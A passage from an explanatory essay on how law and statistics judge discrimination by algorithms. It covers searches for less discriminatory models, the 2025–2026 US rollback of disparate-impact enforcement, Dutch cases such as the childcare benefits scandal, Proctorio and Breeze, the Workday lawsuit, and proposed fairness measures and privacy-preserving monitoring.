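expected mistakes. For an applicant with q = 0.52, this is only 0.04. Selecting an applicant with q = 0.48 instead adds another 0.04. A model could make 150 such swaps among 10,000 applicants and expect about 12 extra mistakes, which lowers its accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. If the people it drops are mostly men and the people it adds are mostly women, the disparity shrinks a great deal for almost nothing. (An employer that made these swaps by looking at each applicant's sex would be discriminating directly. The search is for a model that ignores sex and weighs the other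 features differently.)

Black, Koepke and colleagues draw a legal conclusion from this in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). Unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, another model exists with similar accuracy and different predictions. A company would have to be very lucky to have chosen the one with the smallest disparity. They write that finding that model is difficult, but that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory one than the current model.

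They overstate this a little when they call it a guarantee. A model with different predictions may exist, but the differences may not favour the disadvantaged group, and a developer may not be able to find the model from the available records. Their practical evidence is stronger. Developers produce such models without trying whenever they change a setting or drop a feature.

### How the search works

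Let err(f) be the share of people about whom model f is wrong, and gap(f) the difference between the groups' selection rates. One method is to train models that minimise

err(f) + λ × gap(f)

where λ is a weight of zero or more. With λ = 0 the computer cares only about accuracy. As λ rises, it accepts more mistakes in return for a smaller gap. Another method starts from the company's current model, f₀, and minimises gap(f) among the models for which

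err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the company will tolerate. A developer can train hundreds of models with different features and settings, and throw out any model that another beats on both counts. The models that remain show the smallest gap found at each level of accuracy. The developer needs to know people's sex or race to calculate the gap, but the finished model does not.

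Trial and error can find a better model but cannot establish that none exists. To address this, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, restrict the search to linear models, which add up points for each feature and approve people above a certain total. They write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for each applicant. A solver either returns a less discriminatory model or proves that there is none. Such a proof is very valuable to an honest lender, but it covers only linear models with those features on those records. A different kind of model, or one with a feature the lender had never collected, could still be better.

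### A choice between two models

Suppose an employer uses a program to fill places on a training scheme. The employer has test records for 5,000 men and 5,000 women, of whom 1,850 men and 1,295 women passed the final exam. A search finds an alternative to the current model.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Mistakes | 1,500 | 1,540 |
| Men selected | 1,850 | 1,700 |
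| Women selected | 1,295 | 1,445 |
| Women's rate ÷ men's rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Selected people who passed | 2,395 | 2,375 |

Both models fill 3,145 places. The alternative gives 150 more of them to women and 150 fewer to men, and 20 fewer trainees pass.

The first step is to check whether the alternative model is really less accurate than the current one. Suppose the two models disagree about 600 people, and the current model is right in 320 of these cases and the alternative in the other 280. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the alternative may be just as accurate. With ten times as many records and the same proportions, the difference would almost certainly be real.

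Now assume that it is real. If each failed trainee costs the employer €3,000, the alternative costs €60,000 more, or about €19 for each place on the scheme. That seems cheap for 150 places. It might not be if the scheme trained air traffic controllers and the exam were the last check before they started work. The alternative counts as serving the employer's aim equally well if ε is 0.5 percentage points, but not if it is 0.3. The computer found both models and calculated every number in the table, but the case depends on ε, which a judge, a regulator or the employer has to set.

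### Limits of the search

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of such searches and finds, among other things, that a less discriminatory model is almost always easy to identify in hindsight. In the training example, the employer could add an exception for 20 women who passed but whom the current model rejected, describing each so exactly that the exception fits nobody else. This raises accuracy to 85.2 percent and the ratio to 0.71, but next year the new model will select exactly the same people as the old one would. A claimant who offers an alternative should therefore have to test it on records that were not used in the search, and so should a company that has tried 500 models and reports the best.

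An even split also limits how accurate a model can be. A model that selects fewer men than passed must wrongly reject at least the difference, and one that selects more women than passed must wrongly accept at least the difference. To split the 3,145 places evenly, a model would have to make at least 554 mistakes, so it could be at most about 94 percent accurate. This limit would matter for a nearly perfect model, but it doesn't justify an unequal effect from one that is right 85 percent of the time.

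Laufer and co-authors also prove that the general search problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they find that simple strategies requiring little computation often turn up good alternatives. A company that says it searched and found no alternative should have to show how thoroughly it searched.

### Making some people worse off

Choosing a model only by its accuracy and disparity can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a search finds a third model for the training scheme, which selects 1,500 men and 1,275 women. The ratio improves to 0.85, and the accuracy could easily be 84.6 percent, the same as for the alternative in the table. But 350 fewer men and 20 fewer women get a place than under the current model.

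Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods make groups more equal either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. Philosophers call this levelling down. For example, if a program finds 90 percent of tumours in men and 80 percent in women, a developer can close the gap by making it miss more tumours in men, but this helps no women and some men will die as a result.

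Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. The hospital might require the program to find at least 88 percent of tumours in each group, which the program could meet only by finding more of the tumours in women. This is a much better target for a diagnostic tool, though it leaves open who should choose the 88 percent and what to do if the developer cannot reach it. Minimum rates help less when the number of places is fixed, since each extra place for one group is taken from another, and an employer has to defend that redistribution to the people who lose their places.

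Levelling down is sometimes the right answer. If a firm whose staff are nearly all white gives extra points to their relatives, it should probably stop giving those points to anybody. Nobody had a good claim to them, whereas every patient has a claim to a correct diagnosis. A program that records only the gap before and after the change can produce the same figures in both cases.

### A change in American policy

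A change in policy can alter the legal meaning of the same measured disparity. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review those already under way and reconsider existing court settlements. It also directed the Attorney General to look for ways federal law might override state laws on disparate impact.

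In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel followed on 9 June 2026 with its opinion on Title VII, which the Justice Department presented as helping to carry out the order. The opinion went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII against private employers, and found the agency's guidelines unconstitutional. It kept the three steps but reinterpreted each of them:

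- The claimant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, both when filing the claim and later in the case.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job related.
- The alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

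Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, the ratio of 0.70 gave the employer with the training scheme a reason to validate the program. On the new reading, 85 percent accuracy is more than enough to justify the program, and the alternative probably fails because it is 0.4 points less accurate.

The opinion's main argument is that disparate impact law pushes employers to count people by race. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam, white firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so that an employer is never safe from disparate impact claims. In its view, the law can survive only as a way to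 detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination.

The worry about incentives is reasonable, and the part about job requirements is true. But a disparity alone has never been enough for a claimant to win, because the employer can always defend the practice. The executive order omits this defense when it describes the doctrine as "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the threat of claims has led employers to examine their selection criteria more carefully, and that without such claims workers cannot ask whether a policy that excludes them is justified. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects that the order misunderstands the law and pushes agencies to abandon court orders they have already won.

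*Griggs* is a problem for the opinion because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of it, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company but a weaker one about the law, because the Supreme Court said that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute twenty years later. Reading "business necessity" to mean "helpful" also takes most of the meaning out of the word "necessity".

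A test for hidden intent works poorly for software, because a model may penalise a pattern that no one chose or noticed, and the pattern will nearly always be "rational" in the sense that it predicts something. The opinion also treats neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that picks a model because it narrows a racial gap might therefore face a claim from the applicants who lost out. On that reading, a company is safest if it never searches for such a model, since it then also has no record of an alternative for a claimant to find.

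The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It also expressly leaves aside age discrimination, the ground on which the Workday lawsuit over applicant-screening software is proceeding. A federal official could therefore treat the same ratio from the same program differently depending on whether it compares Black with white applicants or people over and under 40.

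Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has pledged to stop bringing disparate impact cases. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the *Uniform Guidelines* for review.

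Some states have gone the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact, and New York wrote the doctrine into its human rights law. An employer in Newark that uses the training scheme's current model may find that federal investigators are not interested in its 0.70, while state investigators ask why it turned down the alternative. States also have consumer protection laws against unfair practices, which Gillis, Stacy and colleagues see as a possible second route for borrowers, though many states exempt lenders or insurers from these laws. Under the federal version of the unfairness test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. This test openly weighs harm against benefit, which the disparate impact test mostly avoids.

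## How courts and public bodies have judged measured disparities

Courts and public bodies have rarely had to decide whether a particular algorithm discriminates. Five of the better-known disputes concern a tax office's fraud checks, exam software, a dating app, a city's welfare checks and a recruitment platform. The first four are Dutch, and the recruitment platform case is an American lawsuit that is still undecided. The rulings so far on the dating app and the recruitment platform have not relied on any measured difference between groups.

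### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax office treated small errors by parents claiming childcare benefits as fraud and demanded large sums back, which drove thousands of families into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, notes that the tax office's approach hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder than those of Dutch origin.

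The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past applications which new ones staff should check. Between March 2016 and October 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which reported in July 2020, examined what data the office used and whether it needed them, so it could find the nationality field without calculating a selection rate.

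Counting foreign nationality against people looks like direct discrimination. Dutch equal-treatment law covers nationality, but the EU's directive on racial equality does not. A claimant who relies on the directive has to argue that nationality stands in for ethnic origin, which is difficult after *Jyske Finans*. The Authority reasoned in terms of indirect discrimination. It asked whether the tax office had an objective justification for the distinction and found none. Parents without Dutch nationality can qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, so the office could have used their residence status instead. The Authority concluded that the use of nationality was discriminatory and therefore breached data protection law, and in December 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million.

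The Authority ruled against the tax office because the office did not need the information. It treated the case as indirect discrimination, which gave the office a chance to justify itself that it would mostly have lacked if the Authority had called the discrimination direct. The classification did not change the result here, but it could for an agency with a better reason.

Figures on parents' origins mattered more at a later stage. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, published a preliminary investigation into the tax office's methods. The institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the office would have to rebut this when individual parents complained. Group figures could not show why the office had picked any particular parent.

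Deleting the nationality field would not necessarily have closed the gap either. Weerts points out that self-employed childminders often supply less reliable records than large nursery chains, so an agency may check the childminders' customers more often. People whose first language is not Dutch may also make more mistakes on forms, and those mistakes will be treated as fraud under a loose definition.

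### The exam software complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the pandemic. The university used the program Proctorio, which had to detect a student's face through the webcam before showing the questions. Pocornie received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during exams, and ended up working with a lamp shining in her face. She complained to the Institute, whose rulings are advisory.

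In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling that there was enough evidence to presume discrimination. The Institute relied on published research showing that face detection generally works less well for people with darker skin, according to its *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Both sides also agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble. She had no effective way to examine the software, and the EU Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general data.

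The university first cited an outside study that, according to Proctorio's supplier, had found no discrimination, but the study was not public. The university's own login records did not allow a sufficient comparison between Pocornie and other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In its final ruling on 17 October 2023, the Institute found that the university had now shown that Pocornie did not have more problems than other students and that her skin colour had not caused the ones she had. The ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), mentions a poor internet connection and her glasses as other causes. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Institute also did not blame the university for failing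 to test the software in advance, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on the supplier's information.

The university lost on one point, its handling of Pocornie's complaint, which took seven months. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says only that the university had not handled the complaint carefully enough.

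Individual evidence therefore outweighed research on groups. That makes sense for a complaint about one student, because even if a program works worse for dark-skinned people, a particular person's failure can be due to a bad connection. But one student's records are very little help in judging the program. Suppose the face check fails on 2 percent of logins by light-skinned students and 6 percent of logins by dark-skinned students. Even with this threefold disparity, a dark-skinned student who logs in ten times has a 54 percent chance of having no failures, compared with 82 percent for a light-skinned student.

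Login records can also miss harm when students work around detection problems themselves. If a lamp makes a student's face easier to detect, keeping it on will reduce the number of recorded failures. Pocornie said that her white fellow students did not have to take their exams with a lamp on.

To answer the group question, the university would have needed to compare failures by skin colour, which universities do not normally record. The Institute left that question open, but it said that Proctorio or similar software could well lead to discrimination in a different situation, NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports. Naomi Appelman of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, said the case showed how difficult it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates. The rules on evidence still served their purpose, because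 Pocornie did not have to explain how the software worked and the university had to produce the records that only it held.

### The Breeze ruling

The dating app Breeze shows its users a few profiles a day and arranges a date when two people like each other. In a survey, users told the company that its suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. According to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, Thomas Crul, a data analyst at Breeze, wrote that the company suspected its algorithm of reinforcing human prejudices against users with non-Dutch backgrounds. Breeze then asked the Institute what it was allowed to do about this.

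De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius set out the reasoning behind the suspicion:

1. Most Breeze users are white.
2. People often prefer to date someone of their own ethnicity.
3. Non-white users therefore have a lower "match percentage", the estimated chance that two people will like each other.
4. The algorithm favours profiles with a high match percentage, so it shows non-white users less often.

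Each step is plausible. Some published research supports the second, although neither Breeze nor the Institute cited any. But the finding did not rest on a count of how often the app showed non-white users. The algorithm had no data on ethnicity, and Breeze did not know exactly how the algorithm calculated the match percentage.

The Institute accepted the reasoning and, in September 2023, found indirect discrimination. It ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm used only profile texts and users' likes, and had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. But a profile text can reveal a good deal about someone's ethnic origin, so this lack of access does not fully rule out direct discrimination.

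Breeze had asked whether it could adjust the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could improve non-white users' chances. The Institute answered that Breeze had to remove the discriminatory effect because the company had offered no justification for it. Giving non-white users a more equal position would not count as positive discrimination, for which Dutch law sets strict conditions. The Institute had earlier rejected a plan by Eindhoven University of Technology to reserve all its academic posts for women for a limited period. It later approved a version restricted to disciplines where fewer than 35 percent of staff were women.

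The central judgement in the Breeze case was that users may have preferences but the app must not amplify them. Suppose users like 20 percent of the white profiles they see and 18 percent of the non-white ones. If the algorithm predicts likes from these averages alone and always shows the profiles most likely to be liked, it may show no non-white users at all, even though the two rates differ by only two percentage points.

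De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the ruling leaves it unclear whether an app may reproduce preferences without amplifying them. If it may, a group that receives fewer likes could fairly appear less often. Otherwise, Breeze would have to show white and non-white users equally often on average. A program could check either rule, but Breeze would first have to know which one applies.

They also argue that Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm, because finding matches is plausibly a legitimate aim and the algorithm probably does so better than random suggestions. The harder question would be whether another affordable method could work about as well with less harm to non-white users. Breeze had not tried to defend itself, so the Institute did not consider any of this and never decided whether the discrimination was unlawful.

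Breeze would have needed data on ethnicity to check whether an adjustment had worked, and EU data protection law generally bans using such data. It could have asked users for consent, but the users who agreed might not have represented the rest. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias did not originally cover dating apps, though the version in force since July 2026 may. The company could also change the algorithm without measuring anything. One proposal is to make all recommendations mutual, so that whenever the app shows Anna to Ben, it also shows Ben to Anna. This limits how often popular users appear but does not guarantee that unpopular users appear at all.

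### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, for disparities before using it on real applications. The city wanted the model to replace caseworkers' judgement about which new applications needed investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city excluded nationality, sex and age from the model, then tested whether it still treated groups differently.

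In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data, and the gap largely disappeared when they tested the model on past records.

In 2023, the city piloted the model on live applications. Its errors now went in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women wrongly flagged more often. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved it. The city ended the project that November.

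If caseworkers chose whom to investigate, past investigations are a poor guide to new applicants, which may explain why the correction did not hold. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot contains few wrongly flagged people in each group.

As Weerts notes, fraud investigators find out who made errors only among the people they check. A city can therefore count the wrongly flagged applicants in each group but cannot calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants without errors who were flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. If 900 people in the first group and 600 in the second made no errors, the false positive rates are 11 and 17 percent.

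Checking a random sample of applicants would solve this, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed found that hard to arrange. Inspectors felt they were wasting time on people who had almost certainly done nothing wrong. Where violations are rare, the sample must also be very large to find any.

The figures influenced the outcome more directly in Amsterdam than in the three other Dutch cases, since they led the city first to change the model and then to abandon it. The city could still have adjusted the model again and run another pilot, but the pilot it had run gave little reason to expect much benefit. Another attempt might have been worthwhile if the model had spared hundreds of honest applicants an investigation. No court or equality body ruled on Smart Check, so the decision to stop is not a finding of discrimination.

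### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large American employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs have since alleged that it also disadvantages women.

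In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that the company may have acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, she gave preliminary permission for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports three decisions:

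- California's discrimination laws can apply to people outside the state who seek jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.
- The plaintiffs can pursue their claim under federal disability law that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history.
- The claim about Asian American applicants fails because the plaintiffs did not follow the proper procedure for adding it.

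When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. None of these rulings is therefore a finding about what the software does. The claim about employment gaps can go forward before anyone has established that Workday's software penalizes them, and the dismissal of the Asian American claim is not evidence that the software treats those applicants equally.

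Workday calls the claims false. It says that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously. The first point is relevant to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it would not defeat a disparate impact claim. The tests might help Workday, depending on which groups and outcomes they compared. In August 2026, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) still described the discrimination as an allegation.

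If the case reaches a trial, statistics are likely to matter a great deal. Workday has told the court that its customers used the software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. With that many applications, almost any difference between groups would be statistically significant, so the two sides would have to argue about its size and cause. They would also have to decide whether to analyse all the employers together, since a disparity could come from Workday's recommendations, an employer's own requirements or both.

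### Comparing the cases

Missing data had opposite effects in two rulings that the Institute issued within six weeks of each other. Nobody could measure whether Breeze treated ethnic groups differently, but the Institute still found indirect discrimination. In Pocornie's case, the supplier's outside study of Proctorio was not public, and it remained unclear whether the software worked equally well for all skin tones. The main difference between the cases was probably procedural, rather than the strength of the statistical evidence. Breeze had raised the suspicion itself and did not want to refute it, whereas the university disputed Pocornie's complaint and had records it could use to do so.

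The tax office and Workday cases also differ in what a system's list of inputs can show. The nationality field was enough to start an inquiry into the tax office. Workday says its software does not use protected traits, but even if that is true, it would not end the lawsuit.

Group statistics seem more important in a sixth case, which concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. DUO used an algorithm and then staff to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Weerts cites research showing that students with a non-European migration background were six times as likely as students of Dutch or European origin to be selected by staff for a home visit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) classes the process as indirect discrimination because of its disproportionate effect on these students. The Dutch government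 apologised in March 2024. When the difference is this large, the main question left is whether it can be justified, much as in the early European cases about part-time workers. Because the figure concerns selections made by staff, an audit of the algorithm's scores alone could have missed part of the problem.

A court may not need to decide whether a system discriminates. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government's SyRI system for detecting welfare fraud because the law behind it violated the right to privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains.

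### What five cases can support

Five cases are enough to disprove some general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough for each. In Breeze, an equality body found indirect discrimination without a measured disparity. In Pocornie's complaint, evidence of a disparity in similar software created a presumption of discrimination, which individual records then rebutted.

These cases cannot show how often a measured disparity decides the outcome. Four of them come from one country, and the same advisory body handled two of those. The others involve a data protection regulator, a city that made its own decision and a court that has not yet ruled on the facts. None has produced a final court judgment on whether an algorithm's measured disparity was discriminatory.

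The way disputes become public also distorts the sample. Reuters, in the article carried by Claims Journal, reports that there has been little litigation over hiring software, possibly because many applicants do not know that employers use it. Cases in which measuring a disparity worked well are also hard to find, because if a company finds a large disparity and fixes the model before releasing it, there is no complaint or ruling to study.

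Weerts concludes that fairness measures can never replace a court's assessment, because the legal test requires someone to weigh the context. The five cases are consistent with this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because none of the decision-makers tried to apply a fixed numerical rule and found that it failed. The wording of the law is stronger evidence, because it makes the outcome depend on whether a disadvantage is justified and gives no formula for deciding that.

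## Which parts of the assessment can be automated

A program may be unable to determine whether discrimination has occurred because the law contains no formula for weighing a disadvantage against its justification. The program may also lack information about the case, the answer may depend on a question that no data could settle, or the developer may have no authority to decide the matter for other people.

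Speed cameras are an example where all three obstacles have been removed. The camera measures the car's speed, a legislature has already set the limit, and the law lets a computer send the fine, which the driver can contest in court. The fine is valid because the legislature had the power to choose the limit, even though no measurement of traffic proves that 50 km/h is the right one.

### Three obstacles

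A company can often collect the data it lacks. For example, a lender that does not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid can accept a few at random. But some evidence never enters a company's database. In *Feryn*, a case that Wachter and colleagues discuss, an employer had announced that it would not hire immigrants. The EU Court of Justice said the announcement was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the employer could rebut by showing that it did in fact recruit immigrants. A program with only the hiring records might have found nothing wrong, because immigrants who had heard the announcement would not have applied.

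More data would not settle a question of value. In the training-scheme example, more records would give a more precise estimate of how many extra trainees fail under the alternative model, but someone would still have to decide how many extra failures to accept in exchange for a fairer split. Clearer law could help by setting a limit. If a statute required employers to accept a loss of up to half a percentage point of accuracy, a program could apply that rule.

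*FairAgent* (2025) shows what a program can do once someone has made such a choice. Its language-model agents train a prediction model and adjust it until the disparity falls to a set limit. In tests on census and law-school data, the researchers set the limit at 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.01. The agents can find a model that meets the limit, but they can't work out from the census data whether the limit should be 0.05 or 0.04.

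Even a developer who chooses well lacks the authority to make that choice binding. If the developer settled on half a percentage point and most people agreed, a rejected applicant could still go to court, and the judge could ignore the figure. Only delegation could change this, for instance through a statute that let a regulator certify hiring tools or made a program's finding binding unless somebody appealed. But delegation would not correct poor information, so a certified program that relied on distorted arrest records would make the same mistakes as before.

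### Standard evidence for courts

Wachter and colleagues propose automating the statistical evidence and leaving judges to decide whether discrimination occurred. Every organisation that uses an automated system would regularly calculate the same summary statistics, based on conditional demographic disparity, as an early warning system. Developers could use them to look for problems before release, regulators could use them to decide where to investigate, and claimants and defendants would argue from the same numbers.

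Routine testing could find disparities that nobody has noticed or complained about. Grazioso and colleagues also point out that the EU directives define indirect discrimination by the disadvantage that a rule *would* cause, so an auditor can assess a system before it harms anyone.

Wachter and colleagues' demonstration on the Berkeley admissions data shows that the statistics are easy to calculate and read. It does not show that using them would make court decisions more consistent, since the two sides could still disagree about what to hold constant.

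The main weakness is that the organisation under suspicion would run the test. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that, unless regulators intervene, only the organisations that control these systems are likely to have the data and the skills to produce the statistics. A company that sees a worrying figure could keep it private and carry on. Companies would therefore need a duty to report their results to someone outside the company, who would probably also need some power to check them.

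### The Objective Fairness Index

Other researchers have tried to build the legal test into the measure itself. In *Facets of Disparate Impact*, Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) interpret two American cases described earlier, *Griggs* and *Ricci*, to mean that a test is not discriminatory if it is job related and gives people what their performance merits. Comparing only selection rates ignores merit, so they compare what each group received with what it should have received.

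For a group of *n* people, let FP be the number who got the benefit without having the recorded outcome that merits it, and FN the number who had that outcome but did not get the benefit. The group's marginal benefit is

B = (FP − FN)/n

and the Objective Fairness Index for groups *i* and *j* is

OFI = Bᵢ − Bⱼ

B equals the group's selection rate minus its base rate. The index is therefore the gap in selection rates minus the gap in base rates, and it is zero whenever the two gaps match.

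Briscoe and Gebremedhin illustrate this with a small version of *Ricci*, in which 1 of 6 candidates in the first group and 7 of 18 in the second deserve promotion. If the employer throws out the exam and promotes nobody, both groups have a selection rate of zero. But B is −1/6 for the first group and −7/18 for the second, so the index is 0.22, which means the second group lost more. This matches the direction of the Supreme Court's ruling.

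They also applied the index to COMPAS, counting a low-risk rating as the benefit. Like the simpler comparison, it showed that the scores disadvantaged some ethnic groups. Calculated from ProPublica's counts, the index is about −0.12 for Black defendants compared with white defendants. This result is useful because even defenders of COMPAS who trust the arrest records completely have to explain why the errors favoured white defendants.

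But relying on the records is also the main weakness of the index, because whether they are accurate is what a court would most need to investigate. In the earlier example of the company with performance ratings, the program promotes 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, exactly matching the ratings, so the index is zero. If supervisors had marked down 20 good performers in group B, the correct value would be −0.20.

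Mistakes can also cancel out in the index. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. An employer selects the 40 qualified men but picks 40 women at random. On average, 24 of the women selected will be unqualified (FP), and 24 qualified women will be rejected (FN). FP and FN are equal, so the index is again zero, even though only the men were selected on merit.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin derive the threshold, an upper limit of 0.3 in either direction, from how much the index varies across all possible combinations of correct and incorrect predictions. This derivation has little to do with law. Both their version of *Ricci* and the COMPAS figure fall inside the limit. They recommend a stricter limit where predictions should be better than chance, as with reoffending, but somebody again has to choose it.

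### Monitoring with private data

A system that passes its tests before release may treat people differently a year later, once the pool of applicants has changed. Checking it continuously requires up-to-date information about applicants' ethnicity, health or religion, which most applicants would rather not give an employer. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this with multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data.

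In a simple version, three candidates each have a value of 1 if they belong to a minority and 0 if not. Each candidate splits the value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, ignoring any hundreds, and gives one number to each of two organisations.

| Candidate | Value | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Cleo | 1 | 15 | 86 |
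| Sum without hundreds | | 34 | 68 |

The organisations exchange only their sums, which add up to 102. Dropping the hundred leaves 2, so there are two minority candidates, but neither organisation can tell who they are. They can count the minority candidates who were selected in the same way, then divide that count by the first to get the selection rate. An alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published figures, which can obscure the result when few people have applied. Multi-party computation gives exact figures, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council has used it to measure pay gaps without any employer revealing its payroll.

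He and colleagues designed their version with a European job platform that has more than ten million candidates. Job applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer's request for sensitive data, so an employer can rarely rely on their consent. In this design, an independent third party asks them instead, and only after they have heard whether they got the job. The platform built the protocol and a dashboard that displays the results, so the method is practical at that scale. (He and colleagues argued that the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data did not extend to monitoring after release. The broader permission in force since July 2026 may have weakened that point.)

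However, a voluntary survey may not represent all applicants. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 1,000 majority applicants and 20 of 200 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.5 between the selection rates. Half of all selected applicants and half of rejected majority applicants take part in the survey, but only a fifth of rejected minority applicants do. The calculation then covers 100 selected and 400 rejected majority applicants, and 10 selected and 36 rejected minority applicants. It gives selection rates of 20 percent for the majority and 22 percent for the minority, so the disparity disappears from the results even though the cryptography works perfectly. He and colleagues recognise that distrust could distort the sample in this way.

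Very small groups cause a different problem, because the method cannot hide what the result itself reveals. If one disabled person applied for a job and the dashboard shows a selection rate of zero for disabled applicants, the employer knows that person was not selected. Hiding results for small groups would protect their members but leave those groups unmonitored.

### Reviewers who record their reasons

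A less technical proposal is to have a person review the measurements and write down what they decided and why. Before a company releases a hiring tool, for example, a reviewer would record which groups the test compared, which differences it held constant and which alternatives the company rejected. A judge could disagree with any of these choices but would at least know what they were. Courts use preparatory documents to find out why a legislature passed a law, and the reviewer's record would also help where a model has no equivalent.

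Audit software itself increasingly needs review. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes language-model agents that run entire name-changing audits. They write CVs with no sign of the applicant's identity, add signals of sex or ethnicity, compare the scores on nine measures and combine the results into a weighted risk score. The paper recommends that people check a sample of the CVs, since a model instructed to signal an applicant's group may use stereotypes. It also recommends repeated trials before anyone relies on the results in legal matters. Someone must also choose the weights in the risk score.

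Human review does not guarantee fairness. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or because doing so reduces their own responsibility. Reviewers can also add disparities themselves, as the staff who chose Dutch students for home visits seem to have done. A written record makes such problems easier to find only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the program and someone later compares those decisions with the actual outcomes.

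### What New York and the EU require

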